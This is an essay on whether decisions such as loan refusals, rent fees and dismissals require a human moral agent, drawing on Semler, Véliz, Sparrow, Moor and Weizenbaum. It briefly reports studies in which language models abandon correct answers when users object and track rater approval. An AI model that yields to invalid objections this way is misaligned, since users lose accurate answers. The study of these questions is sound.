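# Decisions That Must Be Made by Human Moral Agents

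## The claim that some decisions need a human moral agent

Banks, employers, courts, hospitals and armies increasingly let computers make decisions that change people's lives. Philosophers of technology disagree about whether humans should keep making some of these decisions even where a machine would decide just as well. Those who think they should hold that the person affected has a claim to a decision-maker who can reason morally, which means seeing that person's interests as reasons and acting on them. Their opponents think a decision only has to be correct and fair, so nobody has grounds to complain if a machine makes one that is both.

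A refused loan illustrates the disagreement. A woman asks her bank for £4,000 to replace the car she drives to work. She missed several payments on an earlier debt and explains in her application that she was ill at the time. In one version, a loan officer reads the file, takes the illness seriously, and thinks about what losing the car may do to her job, but refuses because she could not keep up the repayments. In another, a computer system processes the same file, including her explanation, and sends the same refusal with the same reasons. Suppose the refusal is correct. The outcome for her is the same in both versions, so any moral difference must lie in how the bank reached its decision.

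Having a person make the decision would not by itself create that difference. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze describes a loan procedure that consists of gathering the applicant's details, pulling a credit report and deciding based on the score. Goetze observes that the procedure could be essentially the same whether a human or a computer carries it out. A loan officer who only reads off the score gives the applicant nothing that the computer wouldn't. The claim is about a way of deciding that people are capable of but often don't bother to use.

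The applicant is the *decision-subject*, the person about whom someone makes a decision. *Epistemic consideration* is care in finding out and weighing the facts about her, such as checking whether the dates of the illness match the missed payments. *Practical consideration* is treating her interests and claims as reasons when deciding what to do. The officer does this by counting her need for the car as a reason to lend, even though other reasons outweigh it. Either kind of consideration can occur without the other. A swindler may study a victim's finances carefully and give her interests no weight, and a kind officer may care about an applicant's interests but not read her file.

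A *moral agent* is a being that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both, while an infant is only a patient. *Wronging* someone means violating a duty towards them, which is different from merely harming them. In an example from *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025), a man who breaks his arm when the wind knocks him over has no claim against anybody, but a man pushed over by an angry passer-by can demand an apology or compensation. An *automated reasoner* is a system that produces decisions using fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text).

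Philosophers use "moral agent" in different ways. Semler counts eight related ideas behind the phrase, including having obligations, deserving praise or blame, and acting competently in moral matters. Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who can also bear responsibility for them. The definition above is demanding because it requires agents to meet both conditions.

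### The argument in five steps

1. For some decisions, the decision-maker owes the decision-subject practical consideration.
2. Only a moral agent can give practical consideration.
3. Automated reasoners are not moral agents.
4. The consideration that a system's designers or deployers give does not fill the gap.
5. So there is a pro tanto reason against automating those decisions.

A *pro tanto reason* is one that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh, so the conclusion is much weaker than a ban. It would take further argument to establish a *right to a human decision*, meaning a moral or legal claim not to be subject to a fully automated one.

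Anyone who thinks the bank owes the applicant only a correct answer, fairly reached, will reject step 1. Many acceptable decisions ignore the individual. A minimum driving age, for example, applies regardless of how mature a particular fifteen-year-old is. A defender might ground the duty in what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls *recognition respect*, the respect that anyone can claim simply as a person, but would still have to say which decisions carry that duty. Semler draws the line mainly by what the decision-subject stands to lose. Semler finds nothing wrong with letting an AI calendar arrange one's meetings, even though this involves small moral choices about whom to see first. Semler also lets decision-subjects waive their objection, but the waiver has to come from them and not from whoever wants to hand the decision over.

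The dispute over step 2 is about what practical consideration consists of. If treating someone's need as a reason just means that a greater need makes a favourable answer more likely, then a system with suitable weights already does it. A defender of step 2 has to require more than that, and how much more depends on the nature of moral judgment. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* proposes that the missing element is experience. It argues that people grasp why torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain, and that a computer that has felt nothing could know moral facts only superficially. Semler also objects to handing moral decisions to today's machines but disagrees about what they lack, arguing that a being without consciousness could still be a moral agent.

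Step 3 faces a conceptual objection and an empirical one. Some philosophers, including Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, define moral agency by interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, a definition that some computer systems already meet. Semler replies that redefining moral agency in this way needs a reason beyond the wish to include machines. The empirical objection is that AI systems change. The philosopher Martin Peterson, in Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), holds that AI can mimic human decision-making but cannot truly make moral choices. Semler is more guarded, arguing that AI could be a moral agent in principle but that existing systems have no mental states and only a minimal grasp of moral considerations. Semler's evidence includes poor scores on a benchmark of moral concepts and the o1 model's loss of accuracy on longer planning problems. Models have improved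 so much since then that those results are now weak evidence, so the argument relies more on the claim about mental states, which depends less on test scores. Developers are also no longer aiming only to build systems that follow rules. The constitution for the AI model Claude, in a passage that the Prindle Institute quotes, states the aim of cultivating "genuine care and ethical motivation". Critics of step 3 will cite such developments, although stating that aim does not show that anyone has achieved it.

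The five steps support requiring a moral agent, but not specifically a human one, so they would not count against using a future system that qualified as a moral agent. Requiring a human needs a separate defence, which Semler offers through two cases. In the first, a mechanic must decide whether to move a customer up the queue so that she can get home to her sick cat. In the second, a military commander must decide whether to send a soldier on an operation that may kill her. Semler thinks an artificial moral agent could acceptably make the mechanic's decision, since the customer needs only someone who will weigh her claim and answer for the result. But the commander also has a relationship with the soldier, and Semler doubts that a being without feelings could fully take part in it.

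People who build and run such systems dispute step 4. The bank's designers may have argued for weeks over how heavily illness should count. A critic can call that practical consideration, given in advance and to everybody at once, much as legislators give it when they write a law. Another critic will point to *human sign-off*, a person's formal approval of a decision that a system has proposed, and say that the person who approves supplies whatever the system lacks. Semler's observation about dismissal, however, supports step 4. An employee whom a system wrongly selects for dismissal may well have a complaint against the manager who delegated the choice. But that complaint is about the delegation, while the dismissal is what hurt the employee, so the wrong is, in Semler's word, "mislocated".

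Someone can also accept all four premises and still think the conclusion matters little. If the reason against automating is very weak, a modest saving in time or a small gain in accuracy will always outweigh it, and the argument will never change what a bank or a court ought to do. A defender of the argument has to answer this objection case by case, because the strength of the reason and the benefits of automating both vary with the decision.

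### Error, opacity and blame

Semler sorts concerns about automated decisions into three groups. The first is about accuracy, or whether the system reaches the right result. The second is about permissibility, or whether it is acceptable to decide this way even when the result is right. The third is about responsibility, or who answers for harm the system has done. The five-step argument is about permissibility. Most public worry about automated decisions has other sources, and people easily confuse the argument with the complaints that machines err, that they are opaque and that nobody can be blamed when they do harm.

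All of these complaints apply to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts that it massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. The software contained errors, and the machine produced so many cryptic error messages that one operator had learned to ignore them and did not notice that it was set to overdose a patient. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person because poor testing, bad interface design and weak follow-up had all played a part. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of "many hands".

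If the machine's software works, its messages are in plain English, and a named engineer answers for any fault, no moral objection to the machine remains. Suppose the automated loan refusal is likewise correct, the bank explains it fully, and a named manager will answer for any mistake. The five-step argument still applies to the refusal, because no one has treated the applicant's interests as reasons in deciding her case.

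Semler does not list opacity separately, but it arguably bears on all three concerns. If nobody can see how a system works, engineers cannot easily check its accuracy, the applicant cannot learn why the bank refused her, and investigators cannot tell who was at fault.

The most similar complaint is about blame. Computer ethicists speak of a *responsibility gap* when no human had enough control over a system's decision, or could have known enough about it, to be fairly blamed. Goetze notes that improving the system doesn't remove the problem, since even the most accurate one may err and correct outputs may still do harm. Goetze proposes that developers and deployers take responsibility as parents do for a child's behaviour, by explaining, apologising and putting things right. If they all did, the gap would close and the woman who wanted the car would have someone to complain to, but she would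 still not have had practical consideration, which has to be given before the decision is made.

Semler's own argument spans more than one group. It starts from the claim that a system that is not a moral agent cannot wrong anyone. On this view, delegating a decision to such a system turns what should have been a moral action into mere behaviour, and the person subject to the decision loses the standing to say that the decision itself wronged her. Semler treats this as a point about whether delegation is permissible, but thinks it also explains why responsibility is so hard to settle afterwards.

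### Weizenbaum, Moor and the IBM slide

The idea that a computer should not make some decisions, even if it might make them correctly, goes back at least to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning users' statements into questions, and he was startled at how deeply people became involved with it. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes his 1972 warning that no human being was any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which left no basis for challenging it.

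Weizenbaum goes further in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a passage that *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reproduces, he allows that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He then concludes that since nobody has yet found a way to make computers wise, people ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. These statements are in tension, because "always and necessarily" rules out any future computer, while "not now" allows that people might one day be right to give computers such tasks.

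The AI researcher John McCarthy attacked Weizenbaum's book in a draft review. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) confirmed that it was "genuinely a main point" that there are tasks computers should not do, and said he saw no way to set a bound on machine intelligence. He argued that a computer's intelligence would still be alien to some human affairs, because it would learn about the world through different experiences. Computer psychotherapy troubled him even if it "cured" people, because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that people who can neither see nor hear develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's, so different experience need not prevent understanding. The example supports his conclusion less than he wanted, because a person without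 sight or hearing still has a human body and a human upbringing.

The philosopher James Moor gave a more careful reply in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argued that how well a computer can make a given kind of decision is an empirical question, which people can settle by examining the computer's record and the justifications it offers. His example was MYCIN, a program that used over 200 rules to recommend antibiotics. It could explain its advice, and experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence, since an informed outsider can decide well, as a foreign doctor can. He also asked what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". Whether the word referred to the machine's inner workings or to the justifications it could give, he argued, Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always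 reject them.

Moor then rejected three maxims: that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, that humans make better, or that humans cannot override. Against the third, he imagined that computer-driven cars greatly reduced road deaths and that accidents soared whenever people took back control. He proposed judging computer decisions by whether they promote human goals. His one firm limit was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can maintain this limit, because values are already intertwined with computer decision-making. Moor's instrumental outlook is the greater challenge to the five-step argument. If decision-makers are judged only by how well they serve human goals, a duty to give practical consideration matters only insofar as it serves those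 goals.

A slide now often quoted in debates about AI supposedly dates from 1979, the year of Moor's article. It begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Willison, in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced what is known of its origin. A Twitter user posted the image in February 2017 and said it came from internal IBM training in 1979. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivists could not find a copy, so the only evidence for the date is that user's word. The slide's argument is the argument from blame. Moor accepted its premise, writing that one cannot sue a computer and that computers are neither legally nor morally responsible for their decisions. He concluded only that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent the machine is and why it should decide instead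 of a person.

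## How moral reasoning differs from applying rules

A tenant owes her housing association £900 in rent on the first of the month and pays on the ninth. Her father died a few days before the rent was due, and the funeral left her short of money until payday. Under the lease, anyone who pays more than five days late owes a £50 fee and gets a formal warning. She writes to explain, and most people would hope that somebody reads the letter and waives the fee and the warning.

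Cases like this make step 2 of the argument, the claim that only a moral agent can give practical consideration, appealing. A decent person can see why the funeral matters, and it is hard to believe anyone could write down in advance everything a decent person might need to see. Philosophers who think no set of rules could capture good moral judgment call morality *uncodifiable*. Some of them conclude that a computer can never exercise moral judgment because it runs on instructions.

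### Why rules run out

Aristotle discusses this problem in his account of equity in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argues that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. This is not the lawmaker's fault, because human affairs vary too much. Equity corrects the law where its generality leads to a wrong result, and an equitable judge decides as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. Whoever drafted the lease was presumably thinking of tenants who don't bother to pay on time, and would not have wanted to fine a tenant who paid late because she was burying her father.

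John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that however subtle a code is, cases will turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong", a passage that John Danaher quotes in the blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015). Adding a bereavement clause to the lease would run into this problem. A clause about parents would leave out the aunt who brought the tenant up, while a clause about any relative would cover a tenant who repeatedly invents deaths in the family. If the drafter wrote "close and genuine" instead, somebody would still have to make the judgment that the clause was meant to replace.

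McDowell also drew on Wittgenstein, who had pointed out that even a rule like "add two" does not by itself determine how to apply it. People agree on how to continue the series 2, 4, 6 because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and McDowell thought that kindness rests on a similar shared sense. This argument is about what it is to understand a rule, so it cannot show that machines will get the answers wrong, since a calculator adds correctly whether or not it understands addition.

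W. D. Ross left more room for principles. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed a handful of duties, including keeping promises, making up for wrongs, and not harming people. Each always counts, so philosophers would now call them pro tanto reasons. But Ross denied that any rule ranks them when they conflict. The person who has to act must study the situation and form an opinion about which duty is more pressing. The tenant promised to pay on time, and that promise still counts against her, but the association has no formula for weighing it against a death in the family.

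Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *moral particularism*, denies even that a reason must always count the same way. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but not if I find out that you stole it from the library. Dancy concludes that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles. His view is awkward support for the five-step argument, whose conclusion is a pro tanto reason. If no reason counts in every case, the absence of a moral agent might sometimes be no reason at all, so a defender of the argument would do better to rely on Ross.

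In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply to the particularists that reasons may vary with context, but a principle can mention the context. "Return what you borrow, unless the lender had no right to it" deals with the stolen book. They also ask how anyone could have the reliable judgment that particularists admire if moral cases had no manageable pattern. Even if such principles exist, nobody has written them all down, so a programmer automating a landlord's late fees would have only the clauses that somebody has drafted.

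### Systems that learn from cases

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser applied uncodifiability to machines in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), a paper mostly about weapons. In Danaher's reconstruction, they argue that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment were codifiable, and that it isn't. They leave open what moral judgment requires instead, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts on cases until they fit together. They hold that no programmed computer could have any of these, and they cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of explicit instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people rely on. They think the objection, if it is sound, applies to every future machine. Groff and Symons (2023) ask whether anyone could build a machine capable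 of the wise judgment calls that Aristotle expected of a responsible adult.

In *Should we stop killer robots?*, Danaher finds it plausible that moral reasoning can't be codified, but he isn't certain. He thinks the weaker premise is that a machine would need a code of moral rules, which Purves and his colleagues hardly defend. Programmers can instead have a machine work out its own principles from a large set of sample cases, and might one day copy the workings of a human brain. This reply was fairly speculative in 2015, but it is much stronger now that language models answer letters about bereavement without anyone having written rules for doing so.

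McDowell and Dancy deny that moral judgment reduces to principles that people could state and apply. The numbers inside a trained network are not principles of that kind, and nobody could read them as advice on how to treat tenants. A defender of Purves and his colleagues could answer that the network is still a program, and that somebody could in principle write out every step of its arithmetic, but this answer uses "codifiable" in a new sense. To exclude machines altogether, a philosopher would have to show that no computation yields good moral verdicts, and the trouble with bereavement clauses does not show that. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) similarly replies to Purves and his colleagues that if codifiability is the difficulty, it lies in how people program machines, and that an artificial agent need not follow a moral rulebook.

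A careful version of the worry is about new cases. Véliz, whose main argument is about feeling, imagines a programmer who tells a machine not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. The machine then refuses to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the machine is still pursuing the stand-in. A system that learns from human verdicts also pursues a stand-in, though a better one. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) uses the idea of an uncodified moral sensitivity, taken from McDowell, David Wiggins and Martha Nussbaum, to argue against the hope that AI could reliably do the right thing, let alone be a full moral agent. As Semler reports the argument, machines do not share human practices and experience, so in an unfamiliar situation they may miss what matters or weigh it strangely. This is partly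 a prediction about performance, which researchers can test.

Learning from cases also has a drawback that written rules lack. Schieman, writing in the journal *Existenz*, considers a machine that has learned from examples of lawful conduct in war. Such a machine would learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, but perhaps not that the ban has no exceptions. Landlords have a few absolute rules too. They may never go easier on tenants of their own religion, but a system that learned from past decisions might conclude only that religion seldom matters. A written prohibition is safer for such rules, and an association can add one to a system that otherwise learns from cases.

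Uncodifiability is therefore a reason not to let the lease decide the tenant's case, but not obviously a reason to keep the case from a system that learns. Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that a machine could learn to sort right from wrong without using principles, as a particularist would advise, and still never make a moral judgment. For Sparks, making a moral judgment involves stepping back from what one is inclined to do and asking whether it would be right. A system that predicts people's moral verdicts does not step back from its aim of predicting them, and it may also preserve the opinions of imperfect people at one moment in history.

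### The late rent, decided four ways

The difference between reaching the right verdict and seeing the reason for it shows up when different decision-makers handle the same late payment.

Suppose first that the association uses a **fixed rule**. A program compares two dates, finds eight days between them, and adds £50 to the account. It does not use the letter. If the association adds a box for bereavement, ticking it cancels the fee for this tenant and for anyone who ticks it dishonestly. The people who added the box treated funerals as a reason for leniency, and the program only carries out their decision.

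A **statistical model** would use more information. Suppose the association uses records of 20,000 past tenancies to build a model that estimates each tenant's chance of falling into serious arrears within a year, and it penalises late payers whose chance is above 15%. This tenant has paid on time for two years, and the model puts her chance at 6%, so she pays no penalty. That is the right result, but the funeral played no part in it. If the association adds bereavement to the data, the effect depends on what happened to bereaved tenants in the past. If many of them lost income and fell behind, her father's death will raise her estimated chance of arrears and make a penalty more likely. In this model, grief is only evidence about future payments. The designers could instead train it on the decisions of considerate housing officers, and then a funeral would count in her favour because those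 officers counted it in tenants' favour.

A language model can work from the tenant's letter itself. It may pick out details that a form has no box for, such as that she wrote before the rent was due or that she had been her father's carer. It may recommend waiving the fee and give the funeral as the reason. The association can test whether the funeral actually led to the recommendation by altering the letter. The answer should change if the funeral is replaced with a music festival, but not if only the tenant's surname is changed. If the model passes, the funeral does affect what it recommends. The test doesn't show whether the model treats the funeral as a reason for the landlord to be patient or as a feature of letters that people like to see answered kindly.

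A housing officer can take the funeral as a reason to waive the fee. She might also telephone the tenant, or decide that the five-day rule is bad and tell her manager. If she refuses to waive the fee, she will have to answer to the tenant. But if she waives it only because the local paper has been writing about heartless landlords, the tenant keeps her £50 without having received practical consideration. Semler gives a similar example of a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. Semler objects that all of language models' reasons, if they have any, are like this man's.

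### The capacities a moral agent needs

Semler lists four capacities that moral agency requires: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

An action is intentional when the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Toddlers act intentionally, but they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Having a concept means being able to use it flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should be able to think the reverse, and someone who understands how a tenant can wrong a landlord should be able to see how a landlord might wrong a tenant.

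An agent responds to moral reasons when it notices the morally relevant features of a situation, counts them as reasons, and lets them change what it does. A person can fail at any of these three steps. Suppose a tenant writes to a housing office to explain that the rent was late because of a funeral. One officer skims the letter and misses the mention of the funeral. Another notices it but thinks it has nothing to do with rent. A third agrees that it is a good reason to waive the late fee but charges it anyway, because it is late on a Friday and the waiver form is long.

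Moral understanding goes further, because it means grasping why the reasons support the decision. A person with an excellent rulebook could respond to the right reasons without this understanding. Alison Hills, whose account Semler uses, describes understanding why something is so as a set of six abilities. In the tenant's case, someone who understands why charging the fee would be wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can conclude that charging the fee would be wrong from the fact that the tenant was burying her father, and they can supply that fact when given the conclusion. They can also do both in similar cases, such as when a tenant pays late because her child is in hospital. The two abilities that involve similar cases matter most for machines, since they are the hardest to fake by repeating what others have said.

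Paulina Sliwa thinks Hills confuses having moral understanding with being able to express it. A grandmother may know that it would be shabby to charge the fee and be unable to say much about why. Sliwa takes moral understanding to be knowledge of right and wrong, which people can gain in several ways, including through their feelings. A language model that explains itself fluently across many cases has, on Hills's account, at least some of the right kind of evidence that it has moral understanding. Fluency matters less on Sliwa's account, because moral understanding depends on whether the model can know anything about right and wrong.

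### Semler's case against existing systems

In the thesis, Semler argues that existing AI systems do not act intentionally because they have no mental states. Some philosophers think that having a belief means behaving in ways best explained by attributing that belief, while others think it requires inner states that represent the world. Semler thinks AI systems meet neither standard. Language models may answer differently when the wording of a question changes slightly, they do not retain what they picked up in a conversation after it ends, and predicting text gives them little contact with the things the text is about. Semler suggests that genuine agents may need a new design, with lasting memory and the ability to keep learning. Developers have since built systems with stored memories and tools, which partly addresses the problem of forgetting but does not settle whether those systems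 have beliefs.

Semler also considers a less demanding notion of agency. Patrick Butlin argues that some systems act for reasons without having beliefs or desires. These systems learn by trial and reward, look several steps ahead, and choose the actions they predict will bring the most reward over time. Semler replies that even if chatbots fitted this description, their reasons would not be moral ones. Chatbots probably do not fit it, because the "reward model" used in training them predicts how people will rate an answer, not what will happen next in the world.

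The reply about moral reasons depends on how language models are trained. After a model has learned to predict text, people rank alternative answers to the same question. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. The trained model will usually decline to write something sexist. Semler says that it declines because people would rate a sexist answer badly, and that it would have produced sexist answers if the raters had liked them. The model tracks human approval, which is only a rough guide to what makes an action right.

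Semler anticipates the objection that children also learn morality through praise and scolding, and answers that they later become able to reflect on what they have learned and criticise it. A more serious difficulty is that the raters' preferences explain how the model came to answer as it does, but don't settle what the finished system responds to, since the reward model normally plays no part once training is over. Human sympathy may have evolved because it helped our ancestors to survive, but a father comforting his child is not thinking about survival. The training history gives some reason to suspect that a chatbot is tracking approval, but does not prove it.

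Semler grants that existing systems have a little sensitivity to moral matters. A robot vacuum cleaner avoids people's feet, but only in the same way that it avoids table legs. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from an ethicist's verdicts how to balance a patient's autonomy against doing good and avoiding harm, but it could not detect any other considerations, and someone had to enter even these for it. Chatbots detect much more, including offensive remarks that nobody has asked them to look for.

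Most of the thesis's evidence about understanding is out of date, as are its benchmark scores. Some models it described could multiply small numbers but failed almost completely on longer ones, and some struggled with two-step questions such as naming the mother of the singer of "Superstition". In a more relevant 2023 experiment by Wang, Yue and Sun, models often gave up correct answers when a user objected, even if the objection was invalid. A housing officer who changed her mind about the funeral whenever anyone grumbled would not understand why it mattered, so this is still worth testing, whatever the results for current models turn out to be.

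### Feeling, remorse and moral authority

Semler argues that none of the four capacities requires consciousness, meaning subjective experience, such as the way pain feels to the person who has it. A belief that Switzerland is a country, for example, has no particular feel. An agent could want other people to do well without feeling anything about it, and could know that pain is bad and how it affects people without ever having been in pain.

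Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, disagrees. Véliz supervised Semler's thesis, and both think that today's systems are not moral agents. The zombies in the title are imaginary creatures from the philosophy of mind that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. Véliz argues that zombies could not be moral agents because they lack feelings, and that algorithms can't be moral agents for the same reason. In her view, when a robot carries somebody's shopping, the strain on the person's arms is an instruction for the robot and not a reason, because the robot doesn't know what sore arms feel like or care about them. For a being that feels nothing, values would only be "items on a list" with numbers beside them. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that belief alone doesn't move anyone to act morally. She adds that psychopaths can be highly intelligent and know what others think about morality,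 but fail to appreciate it because they lack the relevant emotions.

On this view, the housing officer can take the funeral as a reason because she knows something about loss, even if she has not lost a father herself. Véliz says that people need not have felt every kind of pain, but must know what pleasure and pain are like. Semler responds that having been sad does not tell a person what depression is like. People who have never been refugees can still see that it matters morally whether someone is one. Nobody has any idea what it is like to be an octopus in pain, yet many people understand why it is wrong to hurt one. Semler asks why moral understanding that extends so far beyond a person's own experience should need a small amount of experience to start from. Psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents.

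Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, since nothing is known to have moral understanding without consciousness. The argument shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the matter. All the people in Semler's examples can feel something, and Véliz can reply that this is what makes their reach possible. But Véliz has not shown that only feeling could make a funeral matter to a decision-maker, so relying on her view alone would make step 2 of the five-step argument risky.

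Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, reaches the same conclusion about machines by a different route, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. The doctors could keep the father alive for perhaps ten more years in poorer health, or let him die and use his organs to save three people. Adam asks an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out mortgage payments, and Charles, who lets a mechanic diagnose his car. Brian and Charles are being sensible, but Adam seems shallow, because the decision about his father was his to make. Any remorse over it will also be his, not the app's.

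Sparrow concludes that moral problems, unlike sums and engine faults, belong to particular people. Moral advice also depends on who gives it. The same words may be wise from someone who has lived through a similar choice and trite when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no life that could give its words this authority and no face or body that could show whether it meant them, and Sparrow struggles to imagine that one could ever feel remorse. Textbooks and collections of verdicts also lack moral authority, so a machine lacks it whether programmers write ethics into it or let it learn. The ethics of a machine's decisions therefore rests entirely with its designers and users. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) likewise starts from the view that machines can never bear moral responsibility for what they produce.

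The example of Adam is persuasive because he is deciding about his own father. The tenant's case is different because a colleague will deal with her letter if the housing officer goes on holiday, and she can hardly object that the dilemma was the officer's to resolve. Sparrow's claim about remorse applies better to her case. Whoever sends the warning could later be ashamed of it, and a tenant may reasonably want the decision to come from someone who could be. That is a reason to want a person, but an officer who could feel remorse afterwards may still not have read her letter.

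### What tests of language models can show

In 2023 a group at Microsoft tested several language models for moral reasoning using the Defining Issues Test, which presents a dilemma and asks which considerations matter most. Psychologists use the test to place people on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from fear of punishment, through respect for convention, to reasoning from general principles. GPT-4 reached the top level, supposedly on a par with graduate students. Semler suspected that its training text contained many examples of such reasoning.

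Later work supports the suspicion. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports on how 13 recent models explained their answers to moral dilemmas. Nearly all the explanations used the language of Kohlberg's two highest stages, regardless of the model's size or design or the wording of the prompt. By contrast, few people reason mostly at those stages. In some of the models, the chosen action did not match the justification. If large and small models sound equally high-minded, their tone probably comes more from their training than from how well they reason.

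*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is much more favourable to the models. It divides moral reasoning into identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. People and leading models wrote rubrics for the same moral cases, listing the points a good analysis should cover. The models' rubrics included 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones, and at least 2.26 times as many distinct considerations overall. This is good evidence that models can find what is morally relevant in a case, but weaker evidence of how well they weigh it. An officer could list forty considerations about a £50 fee and might still not see that one of them settles the matter.

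For the tenant, the result matters mainly to epistemic consideration. Her association could now expect a language model to notice things in her letter that a busy officer would overlook, and critics of automation can no longer assume that machines miss such details. Whether those details then act as reasons is a question of moral *competence*, the ability to give acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons, which researchers distinguish from moral *performance*, giving acceptable answers. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues have warned of a "facsimile problem", in which a model copies the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments beneath it. In 2025, Kilov and colleagues tried to measure something closer to competence by scoring how models identify, weigh and combine the relevant features of a case, with ethicists as the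 standard of comparison.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence from moral agency. A system might be good at identifying and evaluating moral considerations without being a moral agent, much as a critic can judge a performance without being able to play.

Better tests could narrow the gap. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes pairs of dilemmas in which the noble-sounding answer is the wrong one. For example, a tenant asking for a fee to be waived might write movingly about a funeral and mention only in passing that it took place two years ago. A model that had only learned to sound compassionate would waive the fee, while one that followed the reasons would question the funeral's relevance to this month's rent. Passing many such tests and holding firm against bad objections would be strong evidence of responsiveness and understanding in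 Semler's sense, since he defines both by what an agent can do. It would not persuade Véliz, who would still ask whether the system felt anything, or Sparrow, who would ask whether it could be sorry.

It would not quite answer Semler's charge about approval either. If a model defies its raters' known preferences to do the right thing, a sceptic can say that its training rewarded that sort of defiance. No answer the model gives could refute this, so answering the charge requires evidence about what happens inside the model when it reads that the tenant's father has died.

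## Choosing which employee to dismiss

A late fee costs a tenant £50, and a considerate landlord can refund it. Losing a job does far more harm and is harder to undo, so dismissal is a tougher test of whether a moral agent has to make the decision. Semler uses an imaginary dismissal to show why, even when today's AI systems choose correctly, it should matter that they are not moral agents.

### Camilla's three options

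Camilla, an executive, must dismiss one of two employees because her company has to cut its budget. They have different strengths and weaknesses, so comparing them takes time and judgment, but Semler stipulates that there is a right answer. Camilla is too busy to work it out. Company policy allows executives to delegate personnel decisions, so she does nothing wrong merely by passing this one on. She can flip a coin, ask her assistant manager, or use the company's AI system.

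Flipping a coin would be wrong because it has only an even chance of picking the right person and cannot give reasons. It might be acceptable if the two employees were equal in every relevant way. Asking the assistant manager is fine because he has a good record with such decisions, can explain them, and is a moral agent. Semler imagines an AI system that is as good as possible without being a moral agent. It has proper access to the company's files, works through the problem in steps, and justifies its answer in ordinary language. The assistant manager and the system would choose the same employee and give the same reasons, and Camilla would have chosen that employee herself.

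Semler holds accuracy constant to find out whether anything else matters. If the system made more mistakes than the assistant, nearly everyone would tell Camilla to ask the assistant, and the example would not test whether moral agency matters. If the system made fewer, its accuracy could hide a weaker reason against using it. But real managers rarely know how a system's accuracy compares with a colleague's. The example can show that there is a reason against using the system, but not how often that reason should prevail.

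Semler thinks Camilla would do wrong by using the system, and explains this by distinguishing actions from behaviour. The assistant forms beliefs about the two employees, wants to choose well, and names one of them intentionally. His choice is an action, and because he is a moral agent, it can be morally right or wrong. The AI system has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so its selection of an employee is mere behaviour, like the coin landing on heads. By using it, Camilla would replace what should be a moral action with mere behaviour.

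Some philosophers find it odd to put a sophisticated AI system in the same class as a coin. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser oppose autonomous weapons but argue that they act in some morally significant sense, since a bullet that chose its own target would be "a very different bullet indeed". Semler replies that a hurricane is far more complex than a gust of wind but is still not an agent. Simulating action does not make something an agent either, since an actor who plays a murderer does not murder anyone.

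The comparison with acting is imperfect because a murder on stage has no victim, whereas the dismissed employee loses her job. But lightning has real victims without being an agent, so Semler is right that neither skill nor consequences make something an agent. Whether a particular AI system has beliefs and intentions is a separate question, and the answer may change as systems develop. If a system does have them, Semler can still argue that animals act without being moral agents, and that a system that acted only as animals do would be performing a mere action where a moral action is required.

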